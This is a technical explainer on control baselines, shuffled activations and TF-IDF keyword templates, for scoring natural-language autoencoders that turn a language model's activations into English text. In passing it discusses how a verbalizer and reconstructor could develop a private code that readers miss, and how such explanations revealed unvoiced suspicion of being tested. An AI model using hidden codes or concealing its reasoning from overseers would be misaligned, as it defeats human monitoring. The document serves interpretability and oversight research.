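# Control baselines for natural-language explanations of model activations: shuffled activations and TF-IDF templates

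## How explanations of activations are scored, and why a score needs a control

A language model processes text as small pieces called tokens, passing each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's internal state for each token is a list of numbers, usually several thousand, called an activation. Activations contain information the model has computed about the text so far, including information that doesn't appear in its output, but people can't read this information just by looking at the numbers. Several methods now describe activations in plain English by giving them to a second language model, which writes a short explanation of what each one contains.

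Natural-language explanations of activations are hard to check because nobody has a list of what a given activation really contains. Researchers therefore score them indirectly. They rebuild the activation from the text and measure how closely the copy matches the original, or they give the text to a reader, usually another language model, and count how often it correctly answers questions about the original situation. Both scores can be high even when the explanation is inaccurate. A control baseline reruns the same pipeline with one source of information removed or replaced. If the score barely changes, the pipeline did not need that source to reach it.

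### From activation to text and back

The clearest case is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a method developed at the AI company Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). An ordinary autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a small code and then reconstruct the input from that code. In an NLA, the code is English text of fewer than 500 tokens.

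1. The target model, the one under study, reads some text. The researchers take its activation $h$ at one layer and one token and rescale it to length 1. For the Claude models in the paper's main evaluations the layer lies two thirds of the way up.
2. The verbalizer, a language model with the target's architecture, receives a fixed prompt that tells it to describe a vector. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation, multiplied by a large constant, takes the place of that token's embedding (the vector through which a word normally enters the network). The verbalizer then writes an explanation $z$ of four or five short snippets.
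3. The reconstructor, a copy of the target cut off at the chosen layer, reads the explanation inside a second fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) turns its state at the last token into a predicted activation $R(z)$. The reconstructor sees neither the original text nor the original activation.
4. The squared distance between $h$ and $R(z)$ is the error.

Training lowers the average of that error over many activations and over the explanations that the verbalizer $V$ may write for each:

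$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

The verbalizer and reconstructor are trained together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with the explanation as input and the true activation as target. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the reconstruction error only through the words it samples. In the NLAs for openly available models, the verbalizer writes a group of explanations for each activation. Each explanation's reward is the negative of its reconstruction error, and the update makes the explanations with higher rewards in the group more likely.

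A fresh copy of the target model was never trained on mid-layer activations in place of words and produces nonsense when given one, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised warm start. They cut texts off at random points, take the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to there. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. The researchers acknowledge that the summary prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by telling Claude to name the features that a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The first explanations therefore imitate Claude's guesses about a model's inner state, which are based only on the text.

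The raw loss is hard to interpret, since its size depends on how much activations differ from one another to begin with. The usual figure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the mean activation, and the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the explanation and always returns the mean. That reconstructor scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than the mean scores below 0. The warm start typically brings an NLA to an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That NLA had therefore reached more than half of its final FVE before its verbalizer was trained for reconstruction.

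FVE already includes one control, the mean, but some other scores don't. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), a study of how activations persist over time, reports an "explained variance" of the same form but divides by the average of $\|h\|^2$, without subtracting the mean. The paper notes that this measures the share of squared length recovered. The difference can be large. Suppose that all activations have length 1 and that their mean has a squared length of 0.5. A reconstructor that always returns the mean then scores 0.5 on the uncentred measure and 0 on FVE. Two activations picked at random would also have an average cosine similarity of 0.5, with no explanation involved.

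### What the objective leaves open

Nothing in the loss refers to meaning. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, the explanation need not be readable or bear any semantic relation to the activation, so long as the reconstructor can use it. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while FVE kept rising. The warm start helps keep the text in fluent English, as does a penalty on the verbalizer for moving too far from the word probabilities it had when the warm start ended, but neither checks whether the explanation is true.

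A false sentence can help the reconstructor. One explanation in the paper included the false claim that a passage on Korean historical records named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. (A later section covers how common such errors are.) The name still helps the reconstructor because it points to the region of activation space where texts on Korean dynasties lie. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a general objection of this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a successful reconstruction proves that the text is sufficient to pick out the activation, but that a text can pick something out while describing it wrongly.

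Chalnev independently developed a method very close to the NLA, and its results support the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev's explanations retrieved the right activation from among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, yet simple linear classifiers beat the same system at sorting those activations into categories. Chalnev took the retrieval figure mostly as a sign that the loop from activation to text and back was working, and drew no conclusion from it about the quality of the descriptions.

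The objection does not show that NLA explanations are empty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took an explanation that pointed to a planned rhyme on "rabbit" and rewrote it to fit "mouse". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the target model's activation. The model's couplet changed accordingly about half the time, so something in the text connects to something the model uses. But Šekrst and Geld make a fair point about a similar edit that applies to this type of experiment too. They argue that the difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may simply respond to it as it would to a changed prompt, and the experiment does not settle what the original state was.

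Scoring by questions helps because it at least tests content. Across five such tests, the explanations for three Claude models became more informative as FVE rose, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6's explanations rose from 83 to 86 percent. The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on the smaller model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 rounds. After that, results on two tests, naming the technique behind a mathematical answer and dating a passage of old prose, declined while the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing guess that longer training removes information that is useful to an auditor but adds little to the reconstruction.

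### Four ways to earn a score without describing the activation

The first is what all activations share. FVE subtracts the overall mean, which removes the simplest shared part, but a single direction can still account for most of the remaining variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that one direction holds 93 to 94 percent of the variance at two layers of the language model Pythia-1.4B, but only 11 percent at the last layer. At those two layers, a text that correctly conveyed only the activation's component along that direction could earn an FVE above 0.9. In the image model DINOv2, the same paper reports an unexplained variance of 0.013 in total and 0.343 for the content alone, about 26 times as much. These figures do not carry over directly to NLAs, which rescale every activation to the same length and so reduce the influence of the rare, very large ones.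 But they show that a high FVE may be much weaker evidence of a good explanation at one layer than at another. The shuffled-activation control pairs each explanation with an activation it was not written for, so the explanation can score only on what the activations have in common. FVE should then fall to about zero or below.

Surface vocabulary can also raise the score. An activation reflects the words around it, so an explanation that repeats a few of them may help the reconstructor get close to the right activation, even if it says nothing correct about what the model is doing with those words. In the extreme case, the verbalizer copies out the input. Bazzani and Mossing list this among the degenerate solutions to the objective, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find explanations that quote whole sentences from the context. They correctly argue that complete copying is impossible because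 their contexts are longer than the 500 tokens available, but the last few sentences would fit easily. A keyword template measures how well the words score on their own. It keeps the most distinctive words of the text, chosen by TF-IDF (a weight that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in the rest), and discards everything the explanation says about them.

An explanation can also score well because of what the explaining model already knows. The verbalizer and reconstructor are both full language models. From a faint hint of "medical case notes", either can fill in the structure, tone and likely next sentence of such notes, and will often be right. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say their most serious worry about faithfulness is that the verbalizer could draw inferences that go beyond the activation and describe structure that is not there. They also concede that a language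 model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their question tests. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related objection as the usual one to such methods: a model trained to predict nearby tokens can answer by rewriting the text without using the activation. The text-only control gives a model the input text but not the activation, and whatever the model gets right cannot count as information that only the activation could supply.

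Finally, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, since they train together for a long time on a shared reward. The code could use conventions unknown to readers, such as a certain order of snippets, an odd synonym, or a punctuation mark with an assigned meaning. The explanation would still look like English, but readers would miss part of the information it transmitted. Paraphrasing, translating or reordering the explanation removes such a code by changing the wording while keeping the meaning.

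The topical words in an explanation may come from the activation, from a lucky inference, or from both, and no single control can distinguish all the possibilities.

### Three earlier cases

The suspicion behind these controls predates NLAs. Three times in the past decade, researchers removed what an interpretability method was supposed to detect, and the output or the score persisted. Each case drew replies that are relevant to how to build a control.

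The first concerns saliency maps, which highlight the pixels on which an image classifier supposedly based its decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) overwrote the weights of the classifier Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output layer down, until nothing it had learned was left. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced the same maps at every stage. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should. For a third group, the result depended on how similarity was measured. In the maps from Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several stages, and a rank correlation that ignored signs stayed high, but one that respected signs dropped to zero almost at once. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95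 percent accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones, yet Guided BackProp still marked most of each handwritten digit as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which involves no trained model, yields very similar pictures.

Later, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) fixed one of the methods so that its maps respond to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the test instead. It used specially built images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided BackProp highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. The earlier failure therefore depended partly on the images. The check is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran it on a new image model.

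A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. High accuracy used to count as proof that the activations encode the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict the tags. Because the tags mean nothing, a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

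| Probe on the language model ELMo | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

Accuracy alone does not distinguish the two probes. The control shows that the more flexible one could have learned nearly anything, so its 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. This is also a concern for NLAs, because a reconstructor is far more flexible than a network with one hidden layer.

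The main challenge to control tasks came from *Probing via Prompting* (2022). Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 percent on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, and so looked unselective, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that control tasks assume activations hold no information about random labels, when in fact activations hold the identity of the word, which determines its label. Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents them as the baseline for probes, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) refines them. Its probes predict whether a hidden state taken from a chain of reasoning will lead the model to the right answer, which happens more often at some positions in the chain than at others.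 One of its controls shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position, so that a probe gets no credit for recognising the position. All 50 probes still scored higher than this control. Shuffled activations can be refined in the same way, by swapping them only between similar texts, because a swap between unrelated texts is a much easier test.

The third case is the closest to NLAs, because its explanations are in English. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time, and a language model then labels each feature from the passages where it is most active. The label's score measures how well a language model can use it to tell correctly highlighted words from wrongly highlighted ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure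 on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions each: the trained model, three with different kinds of random weights, and a trained model that received fresh noise in place of every word. They scored 100 features per autoencoder. The curves for trained and random models nearly coincided, and only the noise version scored close to chance.

The reason seems to be that features of a random network tend to respond to a single word. In its top examples, one such feature was active only on "tasks", and it is easy to write a roughly correct label for a feature like that. In the trained models, features of later layers responded to more varied words, but the score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average label score does not prove that sparse autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.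 The paper first circulated under a stronger title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a follow-up that tests whether these autoencoders beat random baselines at all, cites it under that title.

The noise version also explains why the random networks did so well. A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives the same word a similar activation each time, and a label can capture that regularity. An NLA trained on a random network's activations could presumably use the same regularity by naming the words in the input, and reach an FVE well above zero even though the network has no thoughts to describe.

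## What shuffled activations show

The shuffled-activation control removes only the link between the text and the target activation. The text is just as fluent and as typical of its verbalizer as before, and the target is still a real activation from the right layer.

### The procedure

1. Take $N$ activations $h_1, \dots, h_N$ from texts outside the training data, and let the verbalizer write an explanation $z_i$ for each.
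2. Draw a random permutation $\pi$ of the numbers 1 to $N$ in which no number keeps its own place, so that $\pi(i) \neq i$ for every $i$.
3. Run the reconstructor on every explanation to get $R(z_i)$.
4. Score $R(z_i)$ against $h_{\pi(i)}$ instead of $h_i$, with the same formula and the same denominator as for the matched score.
5. Repeat with fresh permutations and average the results.

The condition in step 2 matters for small samples. An ordinary random permutation leaves one item in its own place on average, however large $N$ is. With 1,000 activations this hardly matters, but with 40 it would raise the control's FVE (the fraction of variance explained) by about 0.035 for an NLA whose matched FVE is 0.70. About 37 percent of random permutations satisfy the condition, so redrawing until one does is enough.

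The control takes almost no extra compute, because the reconstructions already exist. Computing the distance between every reconstruction and every activation gives an $N \times N$ table. The diagonal holds the matched pairs, and step 5 approximates the average of all the other cells. The retrieval score is the share of rows in which the diagonal cell has the smallest distance.

The shuffled-activation control also works for methods that don't involve reconstruction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that ranks candidate concepts by how well they fit an activation. Its control keeps the candidates fixed and swaps the activation to test whether the ranking changes.

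### The expected score

Let $V$ be the variance of the activations, and $S$ the average squared distance of the reconstructions from the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2, \qquad S = \mathbb{E}\,\|R(z) - \bar h\|^2$$

After re-pairing, the activation $h'$ has nothing to do with the explanation $z$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|h' - R(z)\|^2 = V + S - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h' - \bar h)\cdot(R(z) - \bar h)\big] = V + S$$

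The last term vanishes because $h' - \bar h$ averages to zero and is independent of $R(z)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{re-paired}} = 1 - \frac{V + S}{V} = -\frac{S}{V}$$

For any reconstructor, good or bad, the re-paired FVE depends only on how far the reconstructions are from the mean, and it cannot be positive.

The matched score requires the assumption that the reconstructor returns the conditional mean, $R(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$, which is the average of all the activations that could have produced a given explanation. This is the best output for a network trained on squared error. Under this assumption, the reconstructor's remaining errors are uncorrelated with its outputs, so the variance splits into $V = L + S$ (where $L$ is the matched loss), and the matched FVE is $1 - L/V = S/V$. Re-pairing then flips the sign, so an FVE of 0.70 becomes −0.70. The score falls below 0 because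 the reconstructor makes specific guesses about the wrong activation, whereas always returning the overall mean activation would score 0.

A real reconstructor only approximates the conditional mean, so the two scores will not be exact negatives of each other. The gap between them, matched FVE minus re-paired FVE, equals $2C/V$, where $C$ is the average of $(h - \bar h)\cdot(R(z) - \bar h)$ over matched pairs, the covariance of activation and reconstruction. If the gap is zero, the reconstructions do not covary with their activations overall.

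A zero gap between the matched and re-paired scores does not quite prove that the text is empty. Chen (2026) points out in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that explanations can distinguish between distributions of activations that have the same mean, but the best achievable reconstruction reward is then the same for all of them. For example, one explanation might fit two opposite kinds of activation equally well, while another fits only activations halfway between them. These explanations differ in meaning, but the ideal reconstructor returns the same vector for both, so neither score can reflect the difference.

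If the re-paired FVE is clearly positive, either the shuffle has left some related pairs together, or the mean and variance in the formula come from different activations than the ones under test. The second can happen for good reasons. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applies released NLAs to fine-tuned versions of the models they were trained on. It computes the mean and variance once, from the original model on neutral prompts, so that FVE values are comparable across fine-tunes. But if all the test prompts concern one subject, their activations may lie close together and far from that mean. An explanation can then raise the FVE by describing what the whole test set shares, even when it is paired with another activation from the set.

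Measurements on a released NLA agree with the derivation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests the NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B on 598 passages of web text and scores it by centred cosine, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting the mean from both vectors. The average was −0.001 against mismatched activations. Against the correct ones it was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is the mismatched level and 1 is a perfect copy. If the reconstructor outputs the conditional mean and its vectors vary little in length, the centred cosine is the square root of FVE, so 0.84 would correspond to an FVE of about 0.71.

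### Why raw cosine stays high

Many implementations report cosine similarity without subtracting a mean, and this score does not fall to zero when the pairs are wrong. In the earlier example, the activations have length 1 and their mean has a squared length of 0.5, so the variance $V$ is also 0.5. With an FVE of 0.70, $S$ is 0.35, and the reconstructions have an average squared length of 0.5 + 0.35 = 0.85. For simplicity, we assume they all have the same length, which is then about 0.92.

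For matched pairs, the average dot product of activation and reconstruction is 0.85, and dividing by 0.92 gives a cosine of 0.92. For wrong pairs, only the shared mean contributes to the dot product. It is 0.5, and the cosine is 0.54. An NLA that transmits 70 percent of the variance therefore loses less than half of its raw cosine when every explanation belongs to a different text. The numbers in this table illustrate the arithmetic and are not measurements:

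| Score | Right activation | Wrong activation |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | 0.70 | −0.70 |
| FVE, reconstruction rescaled to length 1 | 0.69 | −0.83 |
| Raw cosine | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Centred cosine | 0.84 | 0 |

The second row matters in practice because the open NLAs rescale both vectors before comparing them. Rescaling lengthens the reconstruction, which adds little error when the direction is right and more when it is wrong. A re-paired FVE somewhat below the negative of the matched FVE therefore doesn't indicate a problem.

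The calculation also works backwards. If $c$ is the raw cosine for matched pairs and $c'$ the one for wrong pairs, the squared length of the mean is roughly $cc'$, and

$$\mathrm{FVE} \approx \frac{c^2 - cc'}{1 - cc'}$$

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports results from 40 user conversations and a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction misses the true activation by 22 degrees on average, a cosine of about 0.93. Using the explanation of a different conversation adds 23.86 degrees, which lowers the cosine only to about 0.70. The true explanation still beat the explanations of other conversations in all 320 comparisons, and it picked out its own activation among the 40 in 95 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent by chance. The explanations therefore pass the control, even though a cosine of 0.70 for a completely wrong explanation could look like a failure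 on its own. The formula gives an FVE of about 0.60 for these conversations, with a mean whose squared length is about 0.65. Both are rough estimates because they are based on average angles.

### Other ways to shuffle

When explanations are re-paired only at test time, part of the drop occurs because the reconstructor still makes confident predictions from explanations that no longer apply. Retraining the reconstructor on re-paired data removes this effect. The text then contains no information about the target activation, so the best prediction is the mean activation and the expected FVE is about 0. This holds only for pairs the reconstructor wasn't trained on. A model with several billion parameters could memorise many of the mismatched training pairs, as the image classifiers that Adebayo and colleagues trained on shuffled labels did. Drawing a new permutation in every pass through the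 data makes memorising harder.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a similar comparison, with the verbalizer in place of the reconstructor, to choose the constant that scales each activation for the verbalizer. For each candidate value, they compare supervised training on the correct summaries with training on randomised ones, and they pick the value with the largest gap in final loss. A verbalizer trained on randomised summaries can still learn how such summaries usually sound, but the activation doesn't help it predict a particular summary. The gap therefore measures how much information gets from the activation into the text. The researchers call this an imperfect proxy because a larger constant also changes the loss at the start of training.

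**Shuffling within groups** keeps more of the signal because it swaps only activations that share a topic, a document or a token position, so whatever is true of the whole group still holds after the swap. Swapping within token positions is useful because NLA explanations usually describe the last token, and "the text has just ended a line" narrows down the activation without saying anything about the subject. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this problem by taking every activation two tokens before the end of a conversation. Studies that predict brain activity from language models face the same problem with stories, in which neighbouring moments resemble each other. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) therefore includes a control that shuffles blocks within a story, which keeps the local structure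 but breaks the exact order of events.

A common mistake is to accidentally swap in an activation from the same document. Dingeto ran a negative control on a probe by scoring it against the activation one row further down in the dataset. The control should have scored at chance, but it scored 0.163 because adjacent rows were often two positions in the same document and contained the same facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to chance. The same problem can affect any study that takes several activations from each text, as most NLA studies do.

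Small groups cause the opposite problem. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) translates one model's hidden states for use in another, and its shuffled control swaps states only between prompts of equal length. Thirteen samples had no partner, so they kept their own states. The paper reports this and repeats the control on the 383 samples that had partners, with the same outcome.

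**Permuting a vector's coordinates, or replacing it with noise of equal length,** destroys much more information than swapping in an activation from another text. The result has the right length but points in an arbitrary direction, so it loses even the mean that all activations share. In the example above, scoring the reconstructions against noise would give an FVE of −2.7, far below the −0.70 for real activations from other texts, so noise is an easier baseline to beat. In the Pythia study, random vectors of the right length reduced accuracy to zero, which showed only that an arbitrary vector of that length wasn't enough. Showing that it mattered which sample a state came from required the shuffled states.

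The verbalizer also wasn't trained on noise vectors and may write gibberish when given one, in which case a low score reflects the unfamiliar input more than the missing information. Permuting coordinates requires a new permutation for each vector. If every vector gets the same permutation, a retrained model could learn the new order.

### How much of the score is topic

In a swap across a whole collection, even an explanation that said only "tax law" or "football" would lose its score. Swaps within a topic separate the label from the detail, and the law of total variance shows how. Let $\mu_T$ be the mean activation of the texts on topic $T$. Then

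$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\|\mu_T - \bar h\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mu_T\|^2$$

The first term is the variance between topics and the second is the variance within them. Let $\beta$ be the share of the first term in the total. An explanation that names the topic correctly and adds nothing else lets an ideal reconstructor return $\mu_T$, for an FVE of $\beta$. If the explanation conveys the topic and also some detail, then

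$$\mathrm{FVE} = \beta + (1 - \beta)\,\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{within}}$$

where $\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{within}}$ is the fraction of the variance within topics that the explanation accounts for.

Very different explanations can therefore get the same overall score. At an FVE of 0.70, explanations capture 40 percent of what distinguishes texts on the same topic if half of the variance lies between topics, but only 14 percent if 65 percent of it does. If 70 percent of the variance lies between topics, the explanations could be just topic labels.

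Re-pairing within topics leaves the first term of that formula intact and turns the second negative, so the expected score is $\beta - (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{FVE}_{\text{within}}$. This makes $\beta$ easy to estimate, as the average of the matched score and the within-topic one. A reconstructor retrained on pairs shuffled within topics measures it more directly, because its best answer is the topic mean. The next table gives the expected scores for the running example, with half of the variance between topics:

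| Control | What it destroys | Expected FVE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.70 |
| Re-paired across all texts, frozen reconstructor | The link between a text and its own activation | −0.70 |
| Re-paired across all texts, retrained reconstructor | The same link, and the habit of relying on it | 0 |
| Re-paired within topics, frozen reconstructor | Everything finer than the topic | 0.30 |
| Re-paired within topics, retrained reconstructor | Everything finer than the topic, and the habit of relying on it | 0.50 |
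| Noise of equal length as the target | Also the mean that all activations share | −2.7 |

The 0.30 in the fourth row is still positive because this control deliberately leaves the topic in place. The drop from 0.70 is the relevant result.

The value of $\beta$ for an NLA depends on the collection of documents and on how narrow the topics are. It will be larger for a mixture of code, recipes and court rulings than for a set of medical notes. It also grows as the topics get narrower, until every document is its own topic and the only differences left within a topic are between positions in the same document. A within-topic result is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the documents were grouped into topics.

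Both measured results above, Dingeto's and the 320 comparisons, come from swaps between different texts whose topics were not matched. They show that the explanations depend on their activations. The verbalizer receives nothing about the text except the activation, so any systematic difference between explanations must come from the activation. This rules out an NLA that only writes plausible boilerplate. But the 40 conversations were on assorted subjects, so a few words about the subject would probably have been enough to win most of the comparisons.

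The swaps also don't test whether the explanations are true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* repeated its retrieval test after another model had edited the explanations to make a claim false, for example by changing trademark law to copyright law. Retrieval found the original activation 94.9 percent of the time with the edited explanations and 95.0 percent with the unedited ones. An explanation can also be true of activations it didn't come from, as "the user wants help with an email" is true of thousands of conversations. The paper therefore distinguishes an explanation's provenance, meaning which activation it came from, from its truth, and treats this kind of retrieval as a measure of provenance only.

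### How often explanations mention what is absent

Many findings from NLAs are based on the words in the explanations rather than on reconstruction. For example, a researcher sees that a fifth of the explanations mention a certain concept and concludes that the model is thinking about it. The logic of shuffling applies here too, because the count means little without knowing how often the same verbalizer mentions the concept when the concept is absent.

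Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this for 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four open models. Each version had learned to play Taboo, in which it hints at a secret word without saying it. The researchers used neutral prompts that asked for stories, jokes or party plans. For each prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. They then counted how often each fine-tuned model's descriptions mentioned each of the 20 secret words, which gives a table like the one for distances. The diagonal counts hits, and all other cells count false positives.

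Most secret words rarely appeared as false positives, but "book" and "song" often did. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the verbalizations of models with a different secret word, and "song" was also common across models. Both words had high hit rates on their own models, and without the results from the other models, these would have looked like the method's best successes. The paper recommends comparing a fine-tune's verbalizations with those of other fine-tunes before interpreting them.

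The 40 percent figure depends partly on the counting rule, since a mention in any one of four sampled texts counted. The rate for a single text must be between 12 and 40 percent, depending on how much it varies across activations. Sampling more texts raises both the hit rate and the false-positive rate, so the same counting rule should apply to both.

The table was even more useful after Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the NLA further, with an extra reward for naming the secret word. On Qwen2.5-7B models that the NLA had not seen in training, the rate of correct words rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while mentions of the wrong words mostly stayed below 2 percent. This is good evidence that the NLA learned to read the differences better, and not simply to list more concrete nouns. However, it also began to mention "snow" for several models with other secrets, in up to 12.6 percent of cases.

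In another training run, with a smaller reward, nearly all explanations at almost every position came to contain words such as "hint" or "secret". Every model in the test was hiding a word, so these explanations were correct and would have stayed correct if swapped among the models. The paper concludes that the NLA was describing the game regardless of its input. A shuffle could detect this only if it included models that were not playing the game, because a base rate is informative only when the concept is absent from the comparison set. The paper acknowledges controlling for incidental mentions of the secret words but not for this wider vocabulary.

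*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* applied existing verbalizers to twelve Taboo models that hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", and found the secret word in the explanations at 14 to 27 percent of positions. Interpreting this result requires a base rate, such as how often the same verbalizers produce "snow" for a model that hides "moon". The 12.6 percent above can't serve as that base rate because it comes from a specially trained verbalizer reading differences, but it shows that the rate need not be negligible.

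Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two checks of this kind. In one, they looked at five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model switched to it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero throughout, so the NLA was not just naming languages at random.

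The other check concerned evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested. The researchers took explanations at 50 random tokens of each transcript and flagged the transcript if a grader found such a suspicion in any of them. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4 percent) from ordinary Claude Code sessions, which were not tests, and used this rate as an approximate noise floor. The rate was above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion in its output.

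Two transcripts are too few to set a reliable floor, and a rate of 6 percent would be hard to distinguish from it. Both flagged sessions were also about designing evaluations. The explanations correctly reflected that topic, and the grader mistook it for a belief about the model's own situation. Swaps within a topic are meant to expose this same confusion, which ordinary coding sessions seldom cause. The researchers therefore added a harder comparison using real user traffic flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around the model's safeguards, which can look much like a safety test. They report low but nonzero rates across their comparison sets.

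## What keyword templates made with TF-IDF show

Shuffling within a topic shows whether an explanation conveys anything beyond its topic, but that additional information could be just a few well-chosen words. For example, if a passage is about the records of a royal court, the words "dynasty", "king" and "records" may bring the reconstructor close to the right activation, whatever else the explanation claims about the passage. A template explanation puts such words into a fixed sentence and leaves out the claims.

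### From word counts to a template

TF-IDF is short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. Karen Spärck Jones proposed weighting words by their rarity in 1972, for document search. In its simplest form, the weight of the word $t$ in the document $d$ is

$$w(t,d) = \mathrm{tf}(t,d)\cdot \ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(t)}$$

where $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times the word occurs in the document, $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number of documents that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 documents, the passage about the royal court might give these weights:

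| Word | Uses in the passage | Documents with the word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| dynasty | 3 | 50 | 3 · ln 200 ≈ 15.9 |
| king | 2 | 400 | 2 · ln 25 ≈ 6.4 |
| records | 2 | 800 | 2 · ln 12.5 ≈ 5.1 |
| the | 12 | 10,000 | 12 · ln 1 = 0 |

Software often uses a slightly different formula. The Python library scikit-learn adds 1 to the logarithm by default, which gives "the" a weight of 12 in this example and ranks it above "king". Excluding words that occur in too many texts solves this problem. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which uses TF-IDF as a baseline for probes, ignores words that occur in more than 95 percent of its texts or in only one. It also includes pairs of adjacent words and dampens the counts, so that the tenth use of a word adds less weight than the second use.

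The control itself takes five steps:

1. Count the document frequencies on the training texts and keep them fixed.
2. Cut each test text off at the token whose activation is under study. The target model had not read any further at that point, so later words would give the template an unfair advantage.
3. Keep the $k$ words with the highest weights.
4. Put them into a fixed sentence, such as "This text is about dynasty, king and records", and run the reconstructor on it.
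5. Compute the FVE with the same mean and the same denominator as for the explanations.

No NLA study seems to have used TF-IDF templates as a control. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, for example, applies a verbalizer made for layer 20 to activations from all 28 layers of its target model, on 2,000 texts. Its two baselines are a shuffle and a description of random noise. The expected results for templates therefore have to come from theory and related experiments.

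Plain keyword templates are at a disadvantage against NLAs because the top words of a long passage hardly change from one token to the next, whereas the activation does, and NLA explanations usually devote a snippet to the last token. Adding that token to the template (for instance, "The last word is *of*") removes this disadvantage, so any remaining gap comes from the rest of the explanation.

### Keywords from the text or from the explanation

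The keywords can come from the source text or from the explanation, and this choice changes what the control measures. Taking them from the source text, without using the verbalizer, shows how high a score the passage's vocabulary alone can produce. Keywords from the explanation show how much of that explanation's score comes from its vocabulary rather than its claims.

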